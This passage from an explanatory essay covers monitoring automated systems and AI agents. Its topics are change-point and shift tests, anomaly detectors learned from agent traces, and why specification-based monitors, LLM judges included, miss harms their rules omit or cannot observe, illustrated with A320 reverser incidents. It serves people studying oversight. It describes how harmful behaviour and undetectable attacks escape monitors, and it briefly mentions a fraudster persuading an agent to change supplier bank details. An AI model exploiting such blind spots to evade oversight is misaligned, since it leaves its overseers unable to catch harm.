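| CUSUM, *h* = 8 | 430 days | 34 days | 200 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 9.25 | 741 days | 40 days | 240 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 12 | 2,340 days | 53 days | 320 |

At the same false alarm rate, CUSUM detects the bug in 40 days, while the daily limit takes 215. Raising CUSUM's threshold also makes false alarms much rarer while adding little delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that, in general, the time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while an upper bound on the delay grows only linearly.

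These figures assume that the counts are normal and independent, that the bug starts suddenly and adds a constant amount, that *S* is zero when the bug starts, and that the company knows the true mean and standard deviation. The last assumption is the least realistic. If the company estimates the mean from 30 days of records, the standard error is 15/√30, or 2.7 payments, which is nearly half the shift it is trying to detect. If the estimate is too high by that amount, the average delay at *h* = 8 grows from 34 days to about 76. If it is too low by the same amount, false alarms come about every 94 days. A baseline also has to allow for regular patterns, such as more payments on Mondays.

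The daily limit catches some faults sooner than CUSUM does. If the agent suddenly makes 75 extra payments a day, the limit nearly always catches it on day one, while CUSUM usually needs two days. Engineers can run both tests on the same data, and some published schemes combine them.

### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

A monitor that watches several quantities could give each one its own threshold, but it would miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose the company receives an average of 200 invoices a day and makes an average of 200 payments, both with a standard deviation of 15. The two numbers have a correlation of 0.9 because the agent pays most invoices on the day they arrive. One day 185 invoices arrive and the agent makes 215 payments. Each number is only one standard deviation from its average, but payments are unlikely to be above average on a day when invoices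 are below average.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual such a combination is. For a list of values *x* with averages μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each quantity varies and how the quantities vary together,

*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

With two quantities, expressed in standard deviations and with correlation ρ, this becomes

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

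For the odd day, *z*₁ = −1 and *z*₂ = 1, so *D*² = (1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 20. For a busy day with 215 invoices and 215 payments, *D*² = (1 − 1.8 + 1)/0.19, or about 1.05. If both quantities are normally distributed, *D*² exceeds 1.05 on more than half of ordinary days but exceeds 20 on only about one in 22,000. Some detectors compute the same distance on a neural network's internal activations.

The example also suggests running the CUSUM test on the difference between payments and invoices. This difference has a standard deviation of only 6.7, because busy days raise both numbers, so the bug's 6 extra payments are a shift of 0.9 standard deviations instead of 0.4. A CUSUM on the difference, tuned to one false alarm every 430 days, detects the bug after about 10 days on average, compared with 34 on the payment count alone. In this example, the choice of what to observe matters about as much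 as the choice of test.

Detectors that ignore combinations of features can still score well in published comparisons. Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, built a deliberately crude detector that counts how many of a case's features fall below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. It ranked second of five methods on ADBench, a standard collection of test datasets, and did not differ significantly in its results from the recent deep-learning detectors. It can't detect a point in the middle of a ring of normal points, because each of the point's coordinates is within the normal range.

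The Mahalanobis distance fails on the ring too. The centre of the ring is the average of the data, so a point there has a distance of zero, the most normal score possible. A detector that measures how far a case lies from its nearest recorded neighbours would flag that point. Each of these formulas assumes something about the shape of normal data. Röchner and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare detectors within groups of similar applications instead of averaging over all of them.

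### Comparing two batches

The company may want to know whether this week's invoices still resemble last month's, without flagging individual invoices. It can use a two-sample test, which calculates how likely a difference as large as the one observed between the two batches would be if both came from the same source.

For a single quantity, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value *v*, it computes the share of each batch that lies at or below *v*, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares:

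*Z* = sup |*F*_old(*v*) − *F*_new(*v*)|.

Suppose that 60% of last month's payments were under 1,000 euros, but only 45% of this week's were, and that the gap is no larger at any other amount. Then *Z* = 0.15. With 200 payments in each batch, the limit at the usual 5% significance level is about 0.136, so the monitor raises an alarm. With 50 payments in each batch, the limit is about 0.27, so the same gap raises no alarm.

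For many quantities at once, the monitor can test each separately and require stronger evidence from every test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Alternatively, the monitor can use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a function κ that is near 1 for two similar cases and near 0 for two very different ones:

MMD² = average κ within the old batch + average κ within the new batch − 2 × average κ between the batches.

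If the batches come from the same source, cases from different batches are as similar as cases from the same batch, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large the result could be by chance alone, the program shuffles the cases between the batches many times and recomputes the result each time.

A two-sample test on payment amounts would not detect the duplicate-payment bug if the bug picks invoices at random, because the extra payments would have the same distribution of amounts as the rest. Only the number of payments would change. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A company that runs a test every day at the 5% significance level will get one about every 20 days, and because real faults are rare, most of its alarms will be false.

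### What changes, and whether it shows

A distribution shift can affect different parts of the relation between an input *x* and its right answer *y*. Here *x* is an invoice and *y* is whether the company should pay it.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example | Visible without the right answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift, or covariate shift | The inputs. The right answer for any given input stays the same. | Suppliers start to send photographs of invoices instead of digital files. | Yes, with enough data |
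| Label shift | How often each right answer occurs. The inputs within each class look the same as before. | The share of fraudulent invoices rises from 1% to 5%. | Usually, because the mix of inputs changes |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input. | The company stops accepting delivery charges, but suppliers' invoices do not change. | Not if the inputs stay the same |

A monitor can often detect label shift from the system's verdicts. Suppose a network flags 90% of fraudulent invoices and 2% of genuine ones. When 1% of invoices are fraudulent, it flags 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.9% of all invoices. When 5% are fraudulent, it flags 6.4%. The monitor can detect this rise without anyone checking the verdicts. The method fails only if the network flags fraudulent and genuine invoices at the same rate, in which case its verdicts contain no information about fraud. However,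 a new invoice layout that the network misclassifies could also raise the share of flagged invoices to 6.4%, so the alarm doesn't identify the cause.

Concept shift is harder to detect because it can leave unchanged every statistic that a monitor could compute from the network's inputs and verdicts. The network computes its verdict from the input, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of verdicts does too, even if the network is now wrong about every invoice with a delivery charge. To detect the errors, the company has to obtain some right answers, for example by having an accountant recheck a random sample of decisions. If 5% of decisions have become wrong, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

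### How well shift tests work

Much later work on shift detection builds on an experiment in *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). The researchers altered the test sets of two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed some images of one class, or made small changes designed to fool the network. A detector then had to determine whether anything had changed, using between 10 and 10,000 images.

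Each image has 784 or 1,024 pixels, so the researchers first compressed it into a few numbers and then ran two-sample tests on those numbers. The best compression method overall was an ordinary classifier already trained for the task. They took the probabilities it assigned to each class, applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each probability and corrected for the number of tests. The researchers were surprised that these simple tests did about as well as MMD.

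| Size of the shift | Detected with 20 images | With 100 images | With 1,000 images | With 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The detector found large shifts easily but missed almost half of the small ones, even with 10,000 images. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the detector found it in 25% of cases with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. The researchers suggest that searching for individual outliers may work better in that situation.

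The detector also found harmless shifts. It reported a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, which researchers had long treated as random samples from one source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference is highly statistically significant, but the classifier still performs well. In another test, the detector flagged photographs of objects taken from new angles, although they did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

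To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old images from new. They then obtained correct labels for the images it classified as new with the highest confidence, and checked the original network on those. This required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images. Some labels are therefore still necessary, as they are for detecting concept shift.

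### Learning an agent's usual sequence of steps

A baseline for an AI agent has to describe the order of its steps as well as their number. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, learn a state machine from recorded runs. Runtime verification derives its state machine from a rule somebody wrote, whereas this one summarises what agents actually did, in failed runs as well as successful ones. The construction has four steps:

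1. A program replaces each message in a run with a short label for the activity, such as "search", "edit" or "submit". The twelve public datasets in the study needed between 6 and 42 labels.
2. It arranges all the runs in a tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as their labels agree.
3. It merges all points of the tree that the agent reached by the same activity. Every "search" becomes one state, and a run that goes from search to edit and back to search becomes a loop between two states.
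4. It deletes any transition that occurred only once in all the records, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The result has one state for each activity plus a starting state, and the program builds it in about a tenth of a second or less. It also counts how often each activity *a* follows each state *q*, and estimates the probability as

*P*(*a* | *q*) = (*C*(*q*, *a*) + 1) / (total count for *q* + number of activities).

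The added 1 gives an activity that never occurred a probability above zero. The surprise of a step is −log₂ *P*. Suppose there are four activities and the records contain 96 steps from "search", of which 70 led to "edit" and none to "submit". An edit straight after a search then has a probability of 0.71 and a surprise of 0.5 bits, while a submission has a probability of 0.01 and a surprise of 6.6 bits.

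The machine rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled. When they replaced a tenth of the steps in a run with other activities from the same list, the machine distinguished altered runs from real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.917. But whether a run fit the machine did not predict whether the agent had succeeded, with an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. Failed runs consist of the same permissible steps as successful ones but differ in how often the agent takes them.

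To predict failure, Cho and colleagues therefore computed more features for each run, such as visits to each state, error rates and average surprise, and trained a classifier on runs with known outcomes. On new runs, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 for SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, and 0.94 for a telephone company's customer-service agent. This method requires more than a comparison with past behaviour, because somebody had to label the past runs as successes or failures. An anomaly score that used no labels reached 0.75 on SWE-agent.

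They also simulated a simple monitor that watches SWE-agent while it works. It raises an alarm when the cycle rate, a measure of how often a run returns to states it has already visited, passes a threshold. A stricter threshold caught 11.3% of the failures with 100% precision, and a looser one caught 85.2% with 86.4% precision. A third version, which also uses the number of different states the agent has visited, caught 95.5% with 85.9% precision.

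The last two results are less impressive than they look because SWE-agent failed in 337 of the 400 test runs. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Lift is precision divided by the share of all runs that failed, so a monitor that picks runs at random has a lift of 1.

| Alarm rule | Failed runs flagged (of 337) | Successful runs flagged (of 63) | Precision | F1 | Lift |
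|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 38 | 0 | 100% | 0.203 | 1.19 |
| Cycle rate above 0.750 | 287 | 45 | 86.4% | 0.858 | 1.03 |
| Cycle rate and number of states | 322 | 53 | 85.9% | 0.904 | 1.02 |
| Flag every run | 337 | 63 | 84.3% | 0.914 | 1.00 |

Cho and colleagues point out that a rule that flags every run gets a higher F1 score than the monitor. With so many failures, lift cannot exceed 1.19 for any monitor, so a value of 1.02 is slightly less bad than it looks. The monitor's weakness is clearer in the successful runs, where the combined rule flags 53 of 63 (84%), against 95.5% of the failed runs. Its alarm comes on average after 32% of a run, so stopping the agent at the alarm would save a great deal of computing time, but it would also stop those 53 successful runs.

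The strict threshold is the most useful of the three, although it has the worst F1 score. All 38 of its alarms fell on failed runs. Alarms placed at random would do this about one time in a thousand, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An operator could let this rule restart the agent automatically and accept that it misses nearly nine failures in ten.

On other datasets, the combined rule had a lift of 1.27 for an airline's customer-service agent and 0.95 for a retail agent, which is slightly worse than picking runs at random. On another set of software repairs, the monitor flagged nearly every run. AUROC is a fairer measure here because it does not depend on how common failures are. A quarter of the way through a SWE-agent run, the features from the state machine had an AUROC of 0.66.

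### What these detectors do well

Sudden, large changes are the easiest to find. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined test data that had been used to compare many complicated detectors. A single line of code, which mostly checks whether a value jumps by more than some limit, solved 316 of the 367 problems in a widely used collection from Yahoo. This line isn't a finished detector, because they searched for the best limit separately for each problem. But the result means that high scores on such data mainly measure the ability to find abrupt jumps, and are weak evidence that a detector can find a slow drift like the one in the invoice example.

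Broken inputs are often just as easy to detect. In some of the NASA spacecraft data that Wu and Keogh examined, a changing signal suddenly becomes exactly constant, and a program can detect this by looking for three identical values in a row. The invoice company could catch a failed scanner in the same way if every amount comes out as zero. It could also catch an upstream program that starts sending cents instead of euros, because the typical amount would rise a hundredfold.

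A monitor can also look for agents that are stuck by counting loops. Failed SWE-agent runs contained 55 loops on average, compared with 25 in successful runs. Cho and colleagues sorted the failures into two groups. In 44% of them, the agent kept editing the same code over a long run, typically of about 99 steps. The other 56% were short runs, almost all of which ended with an ordinary but wrong submission. A monitor that counts loops has a good chance of catching the long failures but very little chance of catching the short ones. It also needs a baseline from the same kind of task. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, successful runs contained more loops than failed ones, probably because finding the right page takes some exploration.

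A monitor can detect bugs that change how much a system does, even when each action looks correct. The three rules pass every duplicate payment, but CUSUM still raises an alarm after about 34 days because the 6 extra payments a day add up. The alarm shows only that there are too many payments, so an accountant has to find out why. Detection also depends on the bug being frequent. An agent that pays one invoice twice each month adds about 0.03 payments a day to a count that normally varies by 15, and no setting of *k* and *h* would detect that in the company's lifetime.

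## Why does a monitor miss a failure that its specification left out?

If an invoice agent pays one bill twice each month, neither the three rules nor any test on the daily count detects it. A faster, more accurate or more sensitive monitor would not help, because the existing monitor already applies its specification correctly, and that specification allows the second payment.

### The argument

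Let *x* be a behaviour of the system, and let *o*(*x*) be what the monitor observes of it. Let *S* be the set of observations that the specification allows, and *H* the set of harmful behaviours. The monitor raises an alarm only when *o*(*x*) lies outside *S*. Its blind spot is therefore

*M* = {*x* ∈ *H* : *o*(*x*) ∈ *S*},

the harmful behaviours whose observations the specification allows.

This definition does not depend on how the monitor works. A faster monitor produces the same result sooner, and a more accurate one makes fewer errors about whether *o*(*x*) belongs to *S*, but for every behaviour *x* in *M* the correct result is that *o*(*x*) does belong to *S*.

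Sensitivity is less simple, because lowering a detector's threshold changes *S* itself. A control chart with a limit of 230 payments a day accepts fewer days as normal than one with a limit of 245, so it has a smaller blind spot but more false alarms. The invoice monitor can't be adjusted this way. It counts the rules a payment breaks and raises an alarm at one, and the second payment breaks none. The only lower threshold is zero, which would make the monitor hold every payment.

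The blind spot limits the detection rate. If *q* is the share of harmful behaviour in the blind spot and *r* is the share of the rest that the monitor catches, the detection rate is *r*(1 − *q*).

| Share of harm in the blind spot (*q*) | Detection rate with *r* = 90% | Detection rate with *r* = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% |

Improving the monitor helps most when *q* is small. As *q* grows, even a perfect monitor catches a smaller share of the harmful runs, and the absence of an alarm becomes weaker evidence that a run is safe. Suppose that 10 runs in 1,000 are harmful and *q* is 50%. A monitor that catches every deviation and never raises a false alarm flags 5 of the harmful runs. Of the 995 runs it doesn't flag, 5 are harmful, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of harm only from 1% to about 0.5%.

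In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) use the standard engineering distinction between verification, which compares a system's behaviour with its specification, and validation, which establishes whether the specification captures what the people involved want. A monitor that enforces a specification verifies the system continuously, but this cannot validate the specification.

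This argument is close to a tautology, since it amounts to little more than the claim that a monitor enforces what it enforces. It proves that a blind spot can exist but gives no reason to think it is large. If nearly every harmful behaviour also broke some rule, *q* would be close to zero and the blind spot would be of little concern. The value of *q* depends on the system and its rules, so estimating it requires evidence from real specifications.

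### Omission and unobservability

Harmful behaviour can end up in the blind spot for two different reasons, and they need different repairs.

*S* may be too wide. In that case, no harmless behaviour produces the observation *o*(*x*), so the company could forbid that observation without causing any false alarms. *x* is an omission because nobody has done so, and adding a rule that forbids *o*(*x*) would fix it.

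Alternatively, some harmless behaviour *x*′ may give the monitor the same observation as *x*, so that *o*(*x*) = *o*(*x*′). A rule that forbids one also forbids the other. The harm is then unobservable, and the company has to change what the monitor receives. Ferrando's condition for a perfect monitor rules out this situation.

The double payment can belong to either group. Suppose the agent pays invoice 417 on Monday and again on Thursday, and the monitor receives only the supplier, amount, invoice number and sign-off for one payment at a time. The harm is unobservable in this version because the monitor receives identical data for both payments. Any rule that stopped Thursday's payment would also have stopped Monday's, and the supplier would never be paid.

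Now suppose the company also sends the monitor a list of earlier payments. On Thursday, the list contains a payment for invoice 417, and on Monday it did not. The monitor can now separate the two cases, so the unobservable harm has become an omission. One more rule would remove it: the payments for an invoice must not add up to more than the invoice. (A rule that no invoice number may appear twice would be simpler, but it would raise false alarms if the company pays some bills in instalments.)

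The monitor cannot detect some other harms even when a rule forbids them. The company allows the agent to pay only approved suppliers. If a fraudster persuades the agent to change an approved supplier's bank account number, the next payment goes to the fraudster. The monitor checks the supplier's name but never receives the account number, so it cannot distinguish this payment from a legitimate one.

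### When the measurements are identical

Control engineers have worked out exactly when a harmful change leaves no trace in a system's measurements. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied power grids, water networks and similar systems, which they describe with two equations:

*E*ẋ(*t*) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *Du*(*t*)

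Here *x* is the physical state, such as the pressures and water levels in a network, ẋ is its rate of change, and *y* is the list of sensor readings. The signal *u* is zero during normal operation and otherwise represents an attack or a component failure. The matrices *E*, *A* and *C* describe the system, while *B* and *D* determine how *u* affects the physical process and the readings.

The second part of *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) calls a set of attack points undetectable if an attacker who controls them can choose a signal *u* such that, for some starting states *x*₁ and *x*₂,

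*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at all times *t*.

The left side is the record of readings under attack, and the right side is a record that the same system could have produced with no attack. The starting states may differ because the monitor does not know the true one. If the two records are equal, a monitor that raises an alarm on the first must also raise one on the second, where nothing is wrong.

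For example, suppose a tank holds 500 cubic metres of water, and a thief removes 2 cubic metres an hour and adjusts the gauge to hide the loss. After ten hours the tank holds 480 cubic metres, but the gauge still shows 500. No analysis of the gauge readings can reveal the theft, but a second gauge that the thief can't reach would reveal it.

Pasqualetti and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor. A static monitor checks the readings at each moment separately and cannot detect any attack that acts on the physical process. A dynamic monitor uses the system's equations to compare readings over time. It is much harder to evade, because an attack escapes detection only if it excites nothing but the system's "zero dynamics", movements of the internal state that do not show up in the readings. An active monitor also injects test signals into the system. In this model, it detects no more attacks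 than a dynamic monitor, because an attacker can design an undetectable attack without knowing the test signal.

An attack can harm a system while leaving the monitor's readings unchanged. In computer models, one such attack destabilises a power network with three generators, and another steals water from a reservoir. These are worst cases, because the attacker knows every parameter of the system and its full state at all times. An accidental fault would have to match, by chance, the system's zero dynamics, which are internal changes that don't affect the readings. But the definition of an undetectable attack doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so it also covers a fault that happens to leave the readings unchanged.

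### Nine seconds in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. After landing, an A320 slows down using wheel brakes, thrust reversers that redirect the engines' exhaust forwards, and spoilers that rise from the wings and destroy their lift. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in flight, so software keeps them locked until the aircraft is on the ground.

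The software therefore needs a definition of "on the ground". According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the reversers deployed only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each side. The spoilers extended under the same condition, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The wheel brakes had a separate condition that also depended on wheel speed on both sides.

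The control tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. The crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed and banked the aircraft to counteract a crosswind, so the wheels on one side touched down first.

| Time after first contact | Distance along the 2,800-metre runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 770 m | The right main gear touches down at a ground speed of 170 knots |
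| 4 seconds | 1,110 m | The crew selects full reverse thrust, but the reversers stay locked |
| 9 seconds | 1,525 m | The left main gear touches down, and the spoilers and reversers unlock |
| About 13 seconds | About 1,830 m | The wheel brakes begin to work |
| 31 seconds | 2,800 m | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

During the nine seconds, the aircraft covered 755 metres, or 27% of the runway. A rough calculation suggests this distance mattered. Between the second touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by about 1.9 metres per second every second. At that rate, it would have needed about 2,000 metres to stop from its speed at first contact, and it had 2,030 metres left. This estimate is optimistic, because wheels brake poorly when they carry little weight.

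The Main Commission named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The cockpit instruments displayed it, but the crew did not react and continued the landing when they could still have climbed away. The weather was changing quickly, the tower's wind data arrived late, and three tyres had worn treads. The commission also found that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes, and that the manual gave too little information about the longer landing distance. The landing-gear condition was therefore one of several contributors, and a more cautious crew would not have depended on it.

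In the accident, the braking software did exactly what its designers had specified. The specification required the reversers to be locked, even though this was harmful, so a monitor that compared the software with its specification during those nine seconds would have found no deviation.

It is unclear whether this is a case of omission or unobservability. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin analysed the description of the braking system in the crew's operating manual. He listed 30 variables, eight of which stand for conditions in the outside world, such as whether the aircraft has touched down. The computer has only sensor readings for these, and a reading can differ from the actual condition. He attributes the delay in Warsaw to sensors that failed to detect that the plane was on the runway, which would make it a case of unobservability.

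But the commission found that the first contact had compressed the right shock absorber enough to close its switch. The computers had some evidence of a landing, but the rule ignored it because compression was required on both sides. The designers could have required only one side, but one wheel can touch the runway briefly while the aircraft is still flying. Because of poor observation, they had to choose between a rule that misses some real landings and one that sometimes unlocks the reversers too early. Real failures often combine the two causes in this way.

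### The bounce in Copenhagen

A later incident with the same type of aircraft is a clearer case of omission. On 8 April 2022, an A320 from Lisbon landed in Copenhagen in gusty wind. The commander selected reverse thrust just as the wheels touched, then disliked the aircraft's orientation and pushed the levers to full power to take off again. The right engine's reverser closed, but the left engine's stayed open. The aircraft veered left off the runway at very low height and nearly hit obstacles before the commander regained control. The crew shut down the left engine and landed safely on the second attempt.

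The operating procedure forbids this, requiring a full stop once the crew has selected reverse thrust. The designers still considered that a crew might do it, according to the Danish Accident Investigation Board's report on the incident (2024). Each engine has its own control unit, which checks whether the aircraft is on the ground when the thrust lever leaves the reverse position. If it is, the unit issues a command to close the reverser and maintains it for up to eight seconds, even if the aircraft takes off. If the aircraft is in the air, the unit does not maintain the command.

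The designers had assumed firm contact with the ground. In Copenhagen the aircraft bounced slightly as the commander moved the levers. The two control units read the signals a fraction of a second apart, and the investigators concluded that one had received "ground" and the other "air". The recorded data were too coarse to confirm the exact timing, but tests on an identical control unit reproduced the behaviour.

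Investigators removed and tested the reverser hardware and found no relevant fault. The control unit's memory held no fault codes either, because the unit records a fault when part of the system departs from its design, and no part had done so. The Danish Accident Investigation Board treats the missing codes as evidence that the software worked as designed.

The certification rules had the same gap. In 1978 a Boeing 737 crashed at Cranbrook in Canada after its crew aborted a landing because of a snow sweeper on the runway. The aircraft took off again before one of its reversers had closed. Canada then published guidance that requires an aircraft to complete a fixed sequence: land, deploy the reversers, decide to go around, close the reversers, apply full power and take off. The A320 can do this, and its right engine did so in Copenhagen. But neither the Canadian guidance nor the European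 and American requirements included a bounce. The people who wrote these rules had the right kind of accident in mind but left out a close variant of it.

### How large is the blind spot?

The two A320 cases prove that harmful behaviour can satisfy a real specification, even in an industry that writes and reviews its specifications carefully. They can't show how often this happens, because accident investigators study the flights that went wrong. The Copenhagen incident was the first known case of its kind after more than 95 million landings by aircraft with the same family of engines.

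Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, examined errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing the software of two NASA space probes. Of these errors, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo had "potentially significant or catastrophic effects". The most common source of these safety-related errors was the requirements, the statements of what the software had to do, rather than programming mistakes.

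This suggests that *q* is substantial in some systems, but it isn't an estimate of *q*. Some requirements errors are omissions, such as a condition nobody wrote down, and others are misunderstandings, in which a programmer misreads a correct document. A monitor built from the requirements document would catch the misunderstandings but miss the omissions. The 209 errors are all ones that test engineers found, so each one violated somebody's expectation. The count excludes errors that met every expectation during testing.

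Nobody can calculate *q* from a list of known failures, for the same reason that a test set of known failures overstates a detection rate. But specification mistakes were a leading source of dangerous errors in these carefully engineered systems, so a company with three rules for an AI agent has no reason to assume its own blind spot is small.

### Another expectation may catch the failure

A harmful behaviour that one specification omits will often break some other expectation. In Copenhagen, the software that controls the reversers reported no fault, but the cockpit display showed a separate warning that the left engine's reverser was unlocked. According to Airbus' *Thrust Reverser Selection is a Decision to Stop*, this warning appeared at the moment both main landing gears were off the ground. Another protection had already kept the left engine at idle, so that it did not push backwards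 at full power. The Danish Accident Investigation Board credits that protection with preventing a worse outcome. Both safeguards relied on the general expectation that a reverser is closed in flight, so neither required anyone to foresee the bounce.

Using several monitors is the best practical answer to the problem of failures that one monitor's specification leaves out. A harmful behaviour then goes undetected only if it meets every monitor's expectations. Adding a monitor can therefore reduce the set of harmful behaviours that they all miss and can never enlarge it, but each new monitor also adds its own false alarms.

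How much additional monitors reduce the number of missed failures depends on whether the monitors miss different things, as it does for separately written programs. Two rule sets that the same accountant wrote at the same time probably share most of their omissions. A general check on outcomes, such as whether the bank balance matches the sum of the invoices, is more likely to catch what a list of rules about actions leaves out.

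Even an alarm that works may come too late or reach people who cannot act on it. The unlocked-reverser warning appeared when the aircraft was already veering off the runway. In Warsaw, the pilot noticed almost at once that the wheel brakes were not working and asked his colleague for help, but the crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

### Forbidding whatever is not on the list

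A company could also write a specification that lists what the agent may do and forbids everything else, instead of listing what it must not do. Computer security engineers call this "default deny". The monitor then stops a harmful behaviour that nobody thought of, because it is not on the list of permitted behaviours.

A list of permitted behaviours does work against many unforeseen harms, but the monitor also blocks any harmless behaviour the list omits. With a list of prohibitions, an omission instead lets a harmful behaviour through. Suppose the company lists every kind of payment it expects, and the list covers 99% of its legitimate payments. With 200 payments a day, the monitor holds 2 legitimate payments daily, or about 60 a month. If the agent also attempts one harmful payment a month that the list excludes, about one alarm in 61 is real. A list that covers 95% of legitimate payments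 would produce about 300 false alarms a month.

The accountant who handles these alarms will want to shorten the queue, and the easiest way is to add broader permissions, which bring back the original problem. For example, the permission "Pay any valid invoice from an approved supplier" allows paying the same invoice twice. It would have to say "once" to exclude the duplicate, and anyone who thought to add that word could also have written a rule against double payment. Default deny can't help with unobservable harm either, because a list that excludes a disguised payment also excludes the honest payment that looks the same.

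Blocking an action is also not always safe. The A320 had a default-deny rule that kept its spoilers and reversers off unless the aircraft met certain listed conditions. The designers had good reason for this, because a reverser that opens in flight can be catastrophic. The landing in Warsaw met the conditions nine seconds late. A false alarm on a supplier's invoice takes an accountant a few minutes to resolve, but the same kind of error in Warsaw used up more than a quarter of the distance available on a wet runway.

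### Leaving the decision to a judge

Some rules are so broad that they appear to leave nothing out. A company could replace its specification with a single instruction, "do what the user would want", and ask a person or a language model to apply it to each trace. An accountant who sees both payments of invoice 417 will object to the second, even if no written rule forbids paying an invoice twice.

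The broad rule does forbid every harm that the company would object to. But the monitor cannot apply that rule directly. It can only apply the judge's opinion of what the user would want, so in practice

*S* = {observations that the judge accepts},

and the blind spot consists of the harmful behaviours that the judge finds acceptable. The judge's understanding has become the specification. It is usually a much richer one than three written rules, because it includes common sense and professional habits that nobody has formalised. It also has gaps of its own. If a supplier's contract contains a discount that the judge has never heard of, the judge will approve every payment at full price. And a judge who sees one payment at a time has no more chance of spotting a duplicate than a program does.

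Expert engineers reviewed the A320's reverser logic and were free to object to anything that seemed unsafe, not just to items on a checklist. They considered aborted landings even though no European certification rule required this at the time, but they did not think of the bounce.

People also perform worse as supervisors than this role assumes. Kroll and Berzins point to a large literature finding that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. They lose track of which mode the system is in, rely on it too heavily, tire of its alarms and lose their own skills through lack of practice. A language model does not get tired, but nobody can read its boundary between acceptable and unacceptable the way they can read a written rule. Kroll and Berzins raise this problem for AI systems in general, because their specifications are often implicit in data. Without an explicit specification,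 they ask, "what does one validate or verify against?" The company can test the judge on examples, but only on those it thinks of.

Sometimes the user's wishes are themselves incomplete. Suppose the agent discovers that paying a bill early earns a 2% discount but pushes the company's account into overdraft for three days. The managers may never have considered this trade-off, and they may disagree about it if asked. A judge who decides such a case is making company policy, because there was no earlier answer to get right or wrong.

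### Monitoring the assumptions

Every specification depends on assumptions about the world, and engineers can monitor those assumptions too. The reverser logic was adequate as long as crews followed the procedure and never aborted a landing after selecting reverse thrust. That assumption is easy to check against flight data.

Airbus did so after the Copenhagen incident, using records of 3.4 million flights by 31 airlines. On about one flight in a million, the crew had gone around after touching down and selecting reverse thrust. That rate is imprecise because it corresponds to only three or four flights in the sample. Across the worldwide fleet, it works out at about one such go-around a month. A separate report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) describes an A320 commander who hesitated over a go-around. He moved the thrust levers from full power to maximum reverse,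 back to full power and then to reverse again. The aircraft stopped about 340 metres before the end of the runway.

The figures also show why monitoring assumptions is worthwhile. If the rate of one in a million held throughout the 95 million landings before Copenhagen, crews broke the assumption roughly 95 times before the first known case in which a reverser stayed open for this reason. A monitor that checked only for open reversers would have missed these warnings, while one that counted aborted landings could have alerted Airbus years earlier. European airlines already had to monitor the flight data of aircraft this large. Airbus responded to the count by making the procedure more prominent and developing new software for the engine control units, planned for release in 2025.

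But Airbus counted these go-arounds only after the incident. The data had been available before, but nobody had asked how often they happened. People can monitor only the assumptions they have listed, and that list can have omissions just as the specification can. Counting aborted landings would have shown how often crews broke the procedure, but it would not have revealed the separate assumption that the aircraft stays firmly on the ground while the levers move.

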